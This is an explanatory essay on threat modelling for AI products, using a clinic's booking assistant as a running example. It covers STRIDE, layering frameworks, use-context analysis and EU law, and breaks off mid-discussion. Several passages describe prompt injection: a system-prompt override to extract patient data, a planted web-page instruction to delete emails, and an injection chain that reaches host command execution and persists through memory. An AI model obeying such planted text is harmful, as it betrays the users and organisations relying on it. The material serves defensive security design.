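# Threat modelling for AI products: from the use context to the application, model and platform

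## What threat modelling is and what AI changes

Threat modelling is the study of a system's design to find what could go wrong, early enough to change the design. It developed in computer security, and much of its vocabulary comes from Microsoft, where engineers first wrote down a method in 1999. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to identify concerns about its security and privacy. The written result is a threat model, which describes the system, what can go wrong in it, what its makers will do about that, and how they will check their work.

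Companies now apply threat modelling to products built around language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Some researchers think the older methods are inadequate for these products. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of those methods, which are simple enough to work through on a small website.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling within Microsoft's development process and later became a consultant, organised the work around four questions:

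1. What are we working on? The team describes the system, or the part of it now under development.
2. What can go wrong? It searches that description for threats.
3. What are we going to do about it? The team settles on a response to each threat.
4. Did we do a good job? It checks both the analysis and the fixes.

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of the questions. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. Asking "What can go wrong?" avoids an argument about what counts as a threat. The third question allows a team to reduce, remove, accept or transfer a risk. Removing it is sometimes the cheapest option. In Shostack's example, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents that the company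 never uses again, so the sensible protection is to stop collecting them.

The fourth question began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats, filed them as bugs and fixed them. It later also covered whether the people involved found the work worth repeating. The Manifesto's wording requires only a "good enough" job, which Shostack links to the Manifesto's focus on organisations new to the practice.

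### A small website on paper

For a clinic whose patients book appointments through a website, the first question calls for a list of assets, meaning anything worth protecting. Here the assets are the patients' details, the accuracy of the diary and the clinic's ability to take bookings. The question also calls for a picture of the system, often a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: processes (running code), data stores (files and databases), data flows (information in motion) and external entities (people and systems outside the team's control). In the clinic's diagram, patients and receptionists are external entities, the web server is a process, the appointments database is a data store, and six arrows show data flowing to and from the server. That makes ten elements, the bottom of the range of 10 to 150 that Shostack (2008) gave for a typical diagram in *Experiences Threat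 Modeling at Microsoft*.

Engineers then add dotted lines called trust boundaries. Nobody should trust data or commands that cross one without checking them. Shostack places a boundary wherever the two sides have different levels of privilege. On the clinic's site, the main boundary runs between the patient's browser and the server. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, that an attacker doesn't have to use the software you supply. The booking form may offer only free slots, but anyone can write a program that requests a taken one, so the server must also check that the slot is free.

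Microsoft's engineers used a checklist called STRIDE for the second question, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced it to the company's product teams and distinguished three terms that people often confuse. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes a threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that flaw. Hernan and colleagues paired each STRIDE category with the security property that guards against it. The right-hand column applies these pairs to the clinic.

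| Threat | Property at stake | On the booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in with another patient's password |
| Tampering | Integrity | A patient edits a request and moves a stranger's appointment |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A patient cancels, then denies it, and the site has no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A page shows one patient the reason for another's visit |
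| Denial of service | Availability | A program books every free slot |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A patient's account acquires a receptionist's powers |

By 2006 Microsoft had linked the categories, which stood on their own in 1999, to the elements of the diagram. A process is subject to all six, a data flow or data store to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity to spoofing and repudiation. The clinic's ten elements therefore yield 31 questions (six for the server, three for the database, 18 for the flows and four for the people), which engineers with modest security training can work through in order. Shostack explained in 2008 that the pairings came from an analysis of past vulnerabilities and focused on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. He did not claim that they were universally valid, and thought other organisations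 might extend or replace them.

The categories help analysts recall attacks they already know about but don't teach them new ones. When Hernan and colleagues went through a sales-reporting system element by element, they missed a very simple attack, in which a salesperson submits the same valid figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. They found it only afterwards, using a more detailed checklist.

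### The secure development lifecycle

A threat model is useless if nobody acts on it. Microsoft made threat modelling one step in a larger process, which it traces to its Trustworthy Computing directive of January 2002. Product teams first held "security pushes", short periods of intense threat modelling, code review and testing on software that was already far along. The secure development lifecycle, or SDL (Microsoft's version is the Security Development Lifecycle), then spread the same work across all of development.

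*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes six phases. If the clinic's developers followed them, they would agree security goals with an adviser in the requirements phase and write the threat model in the design phase. During implementation, they would take most care over the code that blocks the worst threats. During verification, they would do another round of review and testing on the finished version. Before release, an independent team would do a Final Security Review, and in the support phase the developers would deal with flaws found afterwards. Microsoft now counts five core phases, with training before them and response after. It has also moved from periodic checks to continuous ones because many services ship daily (Microsoft, 2024). In 2023, it added six requirements, retired six and made major changes to 19.

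In early results, Lipner and Howard reported fewer security bulletins for products that had gone through parts of the SDL, and the web server in Windows Server 2003 needed one bulletin in two years. They thought it was too early to make conclusive claims. Comparing successive versions also cannot separate the effect of threat modelling from that of the training, scanning tools and safer default settings that came with it. Microsoft's central security team ranked threat modelling first among the parts of the SDL, but Lipner and Howard presented that ranking as opinion.

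### Risk assessment, red teaming and compliance

Threat modelling identifies possible harms, and risk assessment estimates how likely and how bad each one would be, so that someone can rank it or decide to accept it. The two often happen together. Lipner and Howard, for example, include a likelihood estimate in their threat-modelling step. Shostack objected that DREAD, a scoring scheme Microsoft had added to its threat-modelling method, produced numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation.

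A red team attacks a working product, or something close to one, as an adversary would, whereas threat modelling can start from a sketch. Penetration testing, the search for exploitable flaws in running software, differs from threat modelling in much the same way. Lipner and Howard took many bugs in a final penetration test as a sign that the earlier phases had failed, and wanted the team to return to those phases instead of just fixing the bugs. Threat modelling and testing can also inform each other. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* describes how Amazon's cloud business uses the threats in its threat models to set the scope of its penetration tests.

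Compliance checking compares a product with requirements written for many products. The clinic can encrypt its database as a rule requires and still show one patient another's appointments because of a mistake specific to its site. The Manifesto's signatories value finding and fixing design problems above "checkbox compliance". A company may well use the same system for both. Microsoft, for example, has an automated compliance engine that collects evidence on whether its products meet the SDL's requirements.

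### What a language model changes

Suppose the clinic adds an assistant to its site, a language model that answers patients' questions, reads the clinic's web pages and incoming email, and can move or cancel appointments. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) attributes the difficulty of threat modelling such systems to their bias towards following instructions, their nondeterminism, and the reach that tools and memory give them.

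The bias matters because instructions and data share one input. On the old site, the server treated a patient's message as data, storing it in a field and showing it to the receptionist. Programming mistakes sometimes let text typed into a form run as a database command. The well-known fix is to set the command's structure in advance and let the patient's text fill only a marked slot. A language model has no equally firm slot. It receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the patient's message and any retrieved document together, and its training to be helpful and compliant does not reliably make it follow only the developer's instructions. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, as Microsoft recommends, but nothing guarantees that the model will interpret the marks correctly.

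Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker enters the text into the product. AWS gives the example of someone using a public-facing application to send a prompt that overrides the system prompt and retrieves other patients' healthcare data. In the indirect form, the text is inside content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In AWS's example, a page contains a planted instruction to disregard the user's earlier requests and delete the user's emails, when the user may have wanted only a summary of the page.

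Nondeterminism means the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so one passed test is weak evidence about the next thousand conversations. How much a rare failure matters depends on scale. Microsoft notes that a behaviour occurring once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment, which implies billions of interactions a day. A clinic with a hundred conversations a day would see the same behaviour about once every 27 years on average.

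When a plain chatbot makes a mistake, a person still has to act on it before it has any effect, but the clinic's assistant has tools and can cancel the appointment itself. If it also keeps notes between conversations, a planted instruction can resurface days later with a different patient. Microsoft warns that failures in such systems can compound rapidly from one component to the next.

### What carries over and what breaks

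*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states that traditional methods such as STRIDE are insufficient for the risks of generative AI. Its experiment applied three methods already adapted for AI to one company's email-processing and reporting system. It did not include plain STRIDE, so it doesn't test that claim directly. One relevant result is that the method modelled most closely on STRIDE missed prompt injection, which the other two found. AWS keeps the four questions and the six STRIDE categories unchanged, and adds public catalogues of AI threats as a source of ideas.

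Most of the older practice still applies when an analyst works through the four questions. The diagram gains elements, including each tool, the memory and the step that assembles the prompt, which Microsoft treats as a separate security boundary. Microsoft also warns that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components. Hernan and colleagues made a similar point in 2006, when they wrote that threats often appear only when someone joins systems together. STRIDE still describes the effects of an injection. Leaked records are information disclosure, and an appointment moved by an outsider's email is tampering. STRIDE is less likely to lead an analyst to the cause, because its pairings come from flaws in conventional software, and several research groups have extended it for that reason. The possible responses to a threat are unchanged. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a guidance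 page for developers, describes the AI version as an extension of traditional practice.

Developers who use a language model can no longer assume that correct code will keep data from acting as instructions. The threat is as old as STRIDE, in which Kohnfelder and Garg listed untrusted data running as code inside a trusted process among the signs of elevation of privilege. They could treat each case as a bug for a programmer to fix, but a language model that takes direction from text is working as intended. The clinic's developers must therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the assistant can reach when one does. To answer the fourth question, they now need a failure rate over many trials rather than a closed bug report.

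Conventional products always carried residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen measures are in place. In 2005, Lipner and Howard saw good reasons to believe that development practice would never produce software free of vulnerabilities, and they told designers to assume that flaws would remain. Shostack's 2008 list of responses included accepting a risk. Microsoft's February account therefore overstates one contrast with AI when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes engineers can mitigate risks completely. However, an engineer who found a particular flaw in a conventional product could usually remove it.

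Microsoft's case is stronger for harm that needs no attacker. Suppose the assistant fluently but wrongly tells a patient that she may eat before an operation. A STRIDE review of the site would find nothing wrong, because nobody has impersonated anyone, altered a record or stolen a password. Microsoft lists several causes of such harm, including users overestimating the system, applying its answers outside their intended purpose, and accepting wrong outputs because the design makes errors hard to spot (overreliance). It adds that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects. For these reasons it counts users' safety and trust among the assets to protect. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat covered accidents, but they had in mind effects on files, registry keys and data in transit. Shostack acknowledged a related gap in 2008, when he blamed phishing on the failure to model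 people as part of the system and said that helping engineers do so was an open problem.

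## How an AI product is divided into layers

In a product like the clinic's assistant, one company may train the model and another may run it on its servers, while the clinic's own developers write the instructions and connect the appointments database. A threat model has to record which part each threat concerns and who can change that part. Most teams do this by dividing the product into layers, but the boundaries differ between published schemes, partly because "layer" has three meanings.

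### Three meanings of "layer"

In some schemes a layer is a group of components that do related work, such as everything that stores or prepares data. Analysts can go through the groups in turn to check that their diagram leaves nothing out.

A layer can also be an area of responsibility. Microsoft describes its AI layers as groups of tasks that either the customer or an AI provider performs, and whoever performs the tasks generally has the security duties too.

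"Layer" can also mean a place to put a safeguard. Microsoft, for example, recommends mitigations in four layers: the model, the safety system, the metaprompt and grounding (the developer's standing instructions and the documents supplied with them), and the user experience.

People can easily confuse the layer a component runs in with who is responsible for it. Suppose a cloud vendor supplies the filter that screens the assistant's replies for abusive text. One engineer says the filter is "in the platform layer" because it runs on the vendor's servers. A colleague takes this to mean that the vendor is responsible for any abusive text the filter lets through, but that depends on the contract and on who chose the settings.

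### Four published schemes

Microsoft's responsibility scheme has three layers. The AI platform includes the infrastructure that runs the model, the training data, and the weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine the model's behaviour. The AI application is the product people use, including any document index, plugins and connections to other systems. AI usage covers what people do with the product and the related access controls, device protection, policies and user education.

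The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, extended this kind of three-layer model in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework includes sector regulation in the usage layer and adds two layers, an information layer for the owners of data and a layer for the company that makes the model. CoSAI intends the layers to stay fixed while the parties responsible for them vary from product to product. The framework is least clear about data. It places suppliers of training data in the information layer but makes the model provider responsible for governing that data. Its appendix also describes the information layer in terms of how end users consume AI, which sounds like the usage layer.

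Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) groups components instead. Google's *SAIF risk map components* lists four groups:

- Data comprises the original sources, the filtering and processing, and the finished training data.
- Infrastructure comprises the model's frameworks and code, the work of training, tuning and evaluation, the storage, and the systems that serve the model to applications.
- Model comprises the model itself and the handling of its inputs and outputs.
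- Application comprises the product and any agents or plugins it calls on.

Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* notes that engineers might normally class framework code as software, but says SAIF treats it as infrastructure because of its role in training. "Infrastructure" in SAIF therefore covers more than the servers that host a finished model. Google's *SAIF Map* also divides the diagram into one half for model consumers, who build products on models, and another for model creators, who train or fine-tune them.

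MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a threat modelling framework for agents, which are AI systems that choose actions and carry them out with tools. Huang (2025) proposed it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It has seven numbered layers, each with its own list of threats. Layer 6, security and compliance, spans all the others, so the layers do not form a simple stack.

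| Scheme and main sense of "layer" | Layers | Model | Data | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (responsibility) | AI platform; AI application; AI usage | Platform | Training data in platform; document index and connected sources in application | Usage |
| CoSAI (responsibility) | AI business and usage; AI information; AI application; AI platform; AI model provider | Model provider | Information, with governance of training data under model provider | Business and usage |
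| Google's SAIF (components) | Data; infrastructure; model; application | Model | Training data in data; stored copies in infrastructure | No group |
| Huang's MAESTRO (components) | 1 foundation models; 2 data operations; 3 agent frameworks; 4 deployment and infrastructure; 5 evaluation and observability; 6 security and compliance; 7 agent ecosystem | Layer 1 | Layer 2, with poisoning of training data also under layer 1 | Layer 7, with the applications they use |

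The choice of scheme affects what an analyst is likely to notice. A team that works through SAIF's four groups will find no heading for the risk that patients trust the assistant too much. Huang does mention over-reliance in layer 7, as a result of inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do.

### Why the model and the platform need separate layers

A simpler division is enough for most purposes. The application layer is the product built around a model, including its prompts, retrieved data, tools, permissions, interface and application-specific filters. The model layer is the trained model and its behaviour. The platform layer is the infrastructure and shared services that host the model, such as computing, isolation between customers, identity, logging and shared safety filters. The use context, meaning the people and the task, surrounds all three layers.

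Microsoft's scheme puts the model inside the platform, which works when one company supplies both. That assumption can fail even on Microsoft's own cloud, where the Foundry service sells access to models from several makers. For models it hosts behind what it calls a serverless API, Microsoft processes the prompts and outputs itself and does not share them with the model's maker. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers the Claude models on either Azure (Microsoft's cloud) or Anthropic's own infrastructure, but Anthropic operates the service in both cases. Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, described Microsoft's share of the work as identity, billing and API management.

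A customer can therefore pick two models from one catalogue and have different companies handle its prompts. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said that a big Dutch bank would not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of the data arrangements. This is one anonymous report, but who handles the data is a relevant question for a threat model. Published accounts also disagree about where content flagged for Anthropic's safety review goes. InfoQ concluded from Microsoft's documentation that it could leave Azure, but according to Anthropic's page, it is stored on Azure when the deployment runs there.

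The repair also depends on which layer failed. If a model follows instructions planted in an email, its maker can train it further, or the clinic can switch to another model. If a hosting fault shows one customer's conversations to another, the company running the service must fix its software, and a better model would not help.

### How the division moves with the service type

Cloud companies distinguish three kinds of service. Under software as a service (SaaS), the clinic buys a finished assistant. Under platform as a service (PaaS), it builds its own assistant on a model someone else hosts. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it runs a model on rented machines. The table applies CoSAI's detailed lists of duties to the clinic.

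| | Finished assistant (SaaS) | Hosted model (PaaS) | Own model on rented machines (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Supplier designs it and its safety systems; clinic configures it and sets business rules | Clinic designs, builds and secures it | Clinic |
| Model | Supplier | Supplier provides it; clinic evaluates and chooses it | Clinic obtains, licenses and deploys it, and answers for its safety |
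| Platform | Supplier | Supplier runs the computing, the API and basic guardrails; clinic decides on fine-tuning | Clinic runs the operating system, model-serving software, guardrails and monitoring; supplier runs the machines, storage and network |
| Use | Clinic, with the supplier's administrative tools | Clinic | Clinic |

These lists are more useful than CoSAI's one-page summary, which labels the provider's side of every layer "provider-managed". That includes rented infrastructure, where the summary labels the customer's side "customer-owned".

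Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists four responsibilities that stay with the customer under every service type: its data, its user accounts and their permissions, the devices its staff use, and its configuration choices. For example, a clinic that buys a finished assistant still decides which records the assistant can open.

Microsoft recommends starting with finished services and leaving custom models to organisations with deep expertise. This advice suits Microsoft's business because it sells finished services, but CoSAI's lists confirm that the customer's work grows at each step towards running its own model. CoSAI also lists what the buyer of a finished service gives up, including most of its ability to see the model's behaviour and training data. With a finished service, the clinic would have less to secure but could also check less of the system. It may well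 use several arrangements at once, such as a finished writing tool at reception and its own assistant on a hosted model, so it needs to decide on the service type for each component.

CoSAI treats platforms for building agents as a variant of PaaS in which the customer defines the workflows and chooses the tools, while the platform's provider supplies the software that coordinates them. Responsibility then also depends on the agent's autonomy, which CoSAI grades from L0 to L5. If a receptionist approves each cancellation before the assistant makes it (L2), the application's developer is accountable for the assistant's behaviour. If staff step in only for exceptions (L4), the developer and the agent platform's provider share that accountability, which is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's rule that each component has one accountable party.

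### Five hard cases

When an item seems to belong to two layers, it usually helps to separate its content from the software that stores or runs it, and to ask who can change each.

**System prompt.** The system prompt belongs to the application layer because the clinic's developers write it and can change it without asking anyone. Google's *Focus on Agents*, which adds a second map to SAIF, also puts system instructions with the application. CoSAI assigns them to the customer under IaaS and PaaS, and to the application's developer when the customer buys a finished service. It lists the model's built-in safety prompts separately and assigns them to the model provider under all three service types. That last assignment is hard to apply when the model runs on machines the clinic rents, because the clinic controls all the text that reaches the model and CoSAI's lists make the clinic responsible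 for every guardrail.

**Retrieval index.** Many assistants search a store of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Microsoft puts the index in the application and Huang puts it in data operations. SAIF's data group covers only training data, so Google places retrieved content in the agent map, under "orchestration". CoSAI calls responsibility for retrieved documents "shared" when the customer builds on a hosted model, which leaves unclear who should delete an outdated leaflet from the clinic's index. The leaflet is application content, because the clinic chose it and can remove it. If the clinic rents the database that holds the index, a database fault that lets another customer read the index belongs to the platform.

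A cloud vendor's content filter is part of the platform, since the vendor builds it, runs it and offers it to many customers. But Microsoft describes what its filter does when filtering is enabled, and enabling it is an application setting. An abusive reply that gets through calls for a change by the clinic if the filter was off, and a report to the vendor if it was on. Microsoft also suggests that developers add the same screening service to their own applications, so one product can appear in both layers. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering, the end user or organisation responsible for carrying it out, and the cloud provider a supporting party, which fits badly when the cloud provider supplies the filter.

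A model that a customer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples, belongs to the model layer but has two makers. Google counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a model creator. CoSAI makes the original provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application's developer responsible for doing it. This seems unfair to the provider if the clinic trains the model on patients' letters and the model later repeats them. Faults can also come from the original model, and Google warns that a backdoor there can endanger every model derived from it. The clinic can run the same test on the original and fine-tuned versions to get evidence about which of them introduced a fault.

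**An agent's long-term memory.** Memory is application data that the agent can write, which makes it riskier than a document index that only staff edit. Planted instructions can persist in it, and Google warns that poor separation may let one user's information reach another. Huang's seven layer descriptions don't mention memory. The nearest fit is data operations, which covers databases and stores for retrieval. Under CoSAI's division of work, the application's developer limits what the agent remembers, the organisation decides which kinds of information it may keep, and the platform provider supplies controls over how long session logs last. If the clinic's assistant saves an instruction from a malicious email, the clinic needs to change what the assistant may save, even if the storage service worked correctly.

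### Failures between layers

An analyst who studies one layer at a time may miss a failure that involves several. Google's own *SAIF Risk Map* supports this objection. It shows the components where each of 15 risks arises, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it, and these are often different components. Prompt injection arises in the model and becomes visible there and in the handling of inputs. The remedies include filtering inputs and outputs, as well as better training and evaluation, which SAIF counts as infrastructure. Other risks arise and are remedied in the same place, such as tampering with a deployed model, which begins in the serving infrastructure and is addressed there. The map records Google's judgement, not measured incidents.

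Huang has analysts divide the system into the seven layers, list the threats in each, and then, as a separate step, look for threats that use more than one layer before assessing risks and planning mitigations. In his example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure running an agent (layer 4) and plants false data in its data store (layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). Huang gives less help with finding such chains. He tells analysts to consider how a weakness in one layer could affect others, but seven layers make 21 pairs, and his own example needs three layers in a particular order.

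Tracing the data through the code is one way to find the chains. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, described a scanner, TITO, that does this automatically. They ran it on what they called a representative agent, which could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The main chain started with a user's message, which the model read and used to choose a tool. The software then ran that tool without checking permission, so a successful prompt injection could run commands on the host machine. Because the agent also saved its conversations, the attack could persist. Four medium-severity findings, each a place where data passed between components unchecked, looked minor separately, but the scan linked them in one path.

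The people who ran this demonstration were promoting their own tool and framework, and they did not report how many real threats TITO missed or how many of its findings were wrong. Their analysis also shows that the layers fit loosely. They call layer 4 "tool and environment interaction" in one passage and deployment infrastructure in another, while Huang's original list puts the misuse of tools in layer 7. The chain is still real, because TITO found it by following data from the user to the tools. An ordinary data flow diagram would show the same path if someone drew the model and its tools as separate elements and followed the arrows.

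In *Taking Maestro in Stride*, the security consultancy Bishop Fox expects teams to use both STRIDE and MAESTRO, since an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The layers give an analyst lists of threats to consider and help to decide who must act on a finding. The diagram is better for discovering how one weakness leads to another, and the analyst can label each step of the path with its layer afterwards.

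Harm without an attacker can also have causes in several layers. If the assistant wrongly tells a patient that she can eat before her operation, the clinic may have left an old leaflet in the index, the model may have omitted the leaflet's warning to confirm with a nurse, and the interface may have shown no source for her to check. Someone reviewing only one of these layers could reasonably call its fault minor, but it looks serious to someone who starts with the patient and the decision she has to make.

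## Starting from the use context

Some analysts begin with the use context: who uses a product, for what task, whom it acts on, what it can access, and how people may foreseeably misuse or misunderstand it. They start there because a model's documentation would not mention, for example, a patient who misreads advice about eating before her operation, and a data flow diagram might show her only as a box labelled "user". Analysts can write down most of the use context before anyone has chosen a model.

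### What to record

A useful record has seven entries: the intended users and their tasks, the people affected who are not users, the data the product reads, the actions it can take and whether anyone can undo them, foreseeable misuse, likely misunderstandings, and the actions it must never take.

Users and affected people need separate entries because they are often different people. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) has a separate question for each. These IBM researchers define users as the people who use a model's output, and affected people as anyone the output may affect, even if they never touch the product. When a receptionist uses a model to write a letter, the receptionist is the user, but the patient suffers if the letter is wrong.

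Misuse includes both fraud and honest use of a product for something its makers did not intend. Misunderstandings can happen even when people use the product as intended, for example when a patient believes the assistant has checked its answer with a nurse. Changing the interface is often the way to fix such misunderstandings.

For actions, Microsoft wants teams to know whether the product acts by itself or only on request, and where it needs a person's approval. It also recommends deciding early which actions the system should never take, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Such a rule is most useful when software can enforce it. The clinic can program a limit on refunds but not a rule like "never mislead a patient", so the risk of misleading patients belongs under misunderstandings.

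Suppose the clinic starts charging a deposit for each booking and uses the same language model in two products. One is a drafting aid that has no tools and writes letters for staff to check and send. The other is an assistant that talks to patients and can refund their deposits.

| Entry | Drafting aid | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users and tasks | Doctors and receptionists, writing letters from notes | Patients, asking about a deposit or requesting it back |
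| People affected who are not users | Patients described in the letters; hospital doctors who rely on them | Other patients with payments in the same database |
| Data read | Medical notes and emails that staff paste in | Patients' messages, payment records, the refund policy |
| Actions, and whether anyone can undo them | None; staff can edit or discard a draft | Sends money to a card; hard to recover |
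| Foreseeable misuse | Asking which patient is most urgent | Inventing an emergency to get a refund; asking for medical advice |
| Likely misunderstandings | Staff assume a fluent letter matches the notes | A patient takes a promised refund for a completed one |
| Must never | Send a letter or change a medical record | Refund more than the patient paid, or pay a different card |

### One model, two sets of threats

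Suppose tests show that the model follows a planted instruction about once in a hundred attempts. To exploit this through the drafting aid, an attacker has to send an email, wait for a receptionist to paste it in, and hope she sends the resulting letter without noticing anything odd. Someone attacking the refund assistant can talk to the model directly and keep trying. After 100 independent attempts he has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a success may move money out of the clinic's account.

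For factual errors, the ranking is reversed, and the drafting aid is the more dangerous product even though it has no tools. If the refund assistant gets the cancellation deadline wrong, a patient may lose a deposit, which the clinic can repay. If the drafting aid leaves a penicillin allergy out of a referral letter, a hospital doctor may prescribe penicillin to a patient who has never heard of the product.

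Some threats are specific to one product. The refund assistant might pay twice when a patient repeats a request, or a patient might deny having received the money. The drafting aid handles medical notes that the refund assistant never reads, so a leak of the drafting aid's conversations would be more serious.

### Why the model alone cannot settle the ranking

The argument for starting with the use has two premises and a conclusion:

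1. The harm that a failure does depends on how people use the product.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed use.
3. Nobody can therefore rank the threats by examining the model alone.

Piorkowski and colleagues support the first premise with the example of a model that occasionally writes false summaries. The fault hardly matters in a summary of a film review for personal use, but it may matter a great deal in a summary of a legal contract. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon is a harder case for this premise, because it is dangerous in almost any product open to the public. The use still affects the risk, because the product's makers decide whether the public can reach the model, but it matters much less than it does with the summaries.

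The second premise is fairly new. Organisations used to train a model for each problem, such as whether to approve a loan, so assessing the model also meant assessing its use. This is no longer so with foundation models, which are large models suited to many tasks. The premise is weaker for a model that is fine-tuned for one job or whose licence forbids certain uses, and a model's maker can also estimate the likely mix of uses. But the maker still could not learn from any of this that a clinic had connected the model to its payment system.

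The conclusion applies to ranking threats, some of which can be found without knowing the use context. A tester who knows nothing about refunds can measure how often the model follows planted instructions, and the clinic can use the result for both products. Piorkowski and colleagues see this reuse as an advantage, because testing is expensive and most organisations get their models from someone else.

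The argument shows only that an analyst needs to know the use before ranking anything, not that the use must come first. Putting it first has a practical advantage, because teams can change decisions about tools and data most easily before they have built anything. If few patients ask for refunds, for example, the clinic could have the assistant prepare each refund for a receptionist to approve. That would remove most of the payment threats before anyone had to analyse them in detail.

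### Assets, attackers and architecture

Microsoft's advice is "Start with assets, not attacks". This makes sense because assets change less than attack techniques do. The clinic will want to protect its patients' records whatever new attack someone discovers next year. An explicit list also helps teams remember assets that are easy to forget. Microsoft believes that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there do the most lasting damage, though it gives no figures.

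In practice, an asset list like this is close to a use-context record. Besides users' safety and trust, Microsoft's list includes the downstream effects of an agent's actions, and an analyst has to know who the users are and what they will do to fill in those items. Microsoft's next step is to find out how people actually interact with the system. The two approaches differ mainly in what an analyst can easily overlook. Microsoft's list names users but no other affected people, so an analyst could miss the patient with the penicillin allergy. A use-context record can describe everyone involved without showing what the clinic most wants to protect, so an asset list needs to follow soon afterwards.

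The best reason to start with attackers is that they ignore the intended use. Microsoft suggests asking who the adversary is, what they want and how the system could help them. AWS records threats in a standard sentence that lists, in order, the source of the threat, the prerequisites, the action, the impact and the assets harmed. Starting with the source works well for the refund assistant, where the motive is obvious, but is awkward for the missing allergy, where the only possible sources are the model and a tired doctor.

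A threat model that starts from the architecture still needs someone to describe how the product will be used. AWS includes the business context and assumptions about users' behaviour in the same first step as its architecture diagrams, and Google begins its primer by assuming that an organisation has already found a business case and defined the problem. Starting from the architecture does give engineers something concrete to work through. AWS asks for diagrams that follow each request to its response and explain what happens at every hop, and expects the builders' documentation to contain much of this already. Paths through several components, like the one the TITO scanner traced from a chat message to a command on the host machine, are hard to find without starting from the architecture.

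A platform team hosting hundreds of customers' products is probably better off starting from the architecture, because isolation between customers matters for all of those products. For a single product, the use context provides information needed for the other three approaches. Neither Microsoft nor AWS reports a trial comparing starting points, so this preference is based on reasoning.

### From a use to a list of risks

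Piorkowski and colleagues proposed four requirements for a method that identifies the risks of a particular use. They drew these from earlier research and from "usage governance", the idea that organisations should govern AI according to how they use it. They did not interview or observe practitioners to obtain them.

1. The method should consider risks from every part of the solution. The researchers name six parts: the use case (a broad domain such as hiring), the specific use, its context, the data, the model and the prompt.
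2. The use should determine which risks are relevant.
3. The method should link each risk to the parts that contribute to it and to the stage of development at which someone can identify it, because knowledge of a system is scattered among many roles.
4. People who know little about AI risks should be able to understand the method, because few organisations have experts on all of them.

To show what such a method might look like, the researchers took five risks from a catalogue published by IBM, including prompt injection, toxic output and hallucination (false output presented as fact). A panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, supplied 14 conditions under which these risks might apply. The researchers turned the conditions into questionnaires for three stages: defining the use, acquiring a model, and using the model for that purpose.

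The researchers' example is a chatbot for a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project's owner answers the first questionnaire. Malicious visitors could type into the chatbot and see its replies, so the method flags prompt injection as a potential risk. A data scientist then reads the model's documentation. If it did not mention screening the training data for toxic content, the researchers would also flag toxic output, because they would have no evidence to rule it out. People then review the flagged risks and decide which ones matter.

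The use context affects the flags less than the second requirement suggests. Answers about the problem, the users and the affected people raise no flags by themselves and only help the reviewers. The prompt injection flag depends on narrower questions about who can send text to the model, and the questions in the published example could miss a threat to the clinic's drafting aid. All the aid's users are staff, so a receptionist would answer that no malicious outsider uses it, but a patient's email could contain planted instructions.

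The researchers did not test whether teams find more of the relevant risks with the questionnaires than without them. They acknowledge that, with so many uses, it is hard to say which details matter. They also set aside effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which don't belong to any one part of a system.

### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act gives the use context legal force. Article 9 requires a risk management system for high-risk AI systems, and much of that duty depends on two terms defined in Article 3.

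The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. It defines a provider, roughly, as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material are evidence of what the provider intends. If a provider tells clinics in a brochure that its booking assistant can answer medical questions, those questions may fall within the intended purpose even if the manual limits the assistant to bookings.

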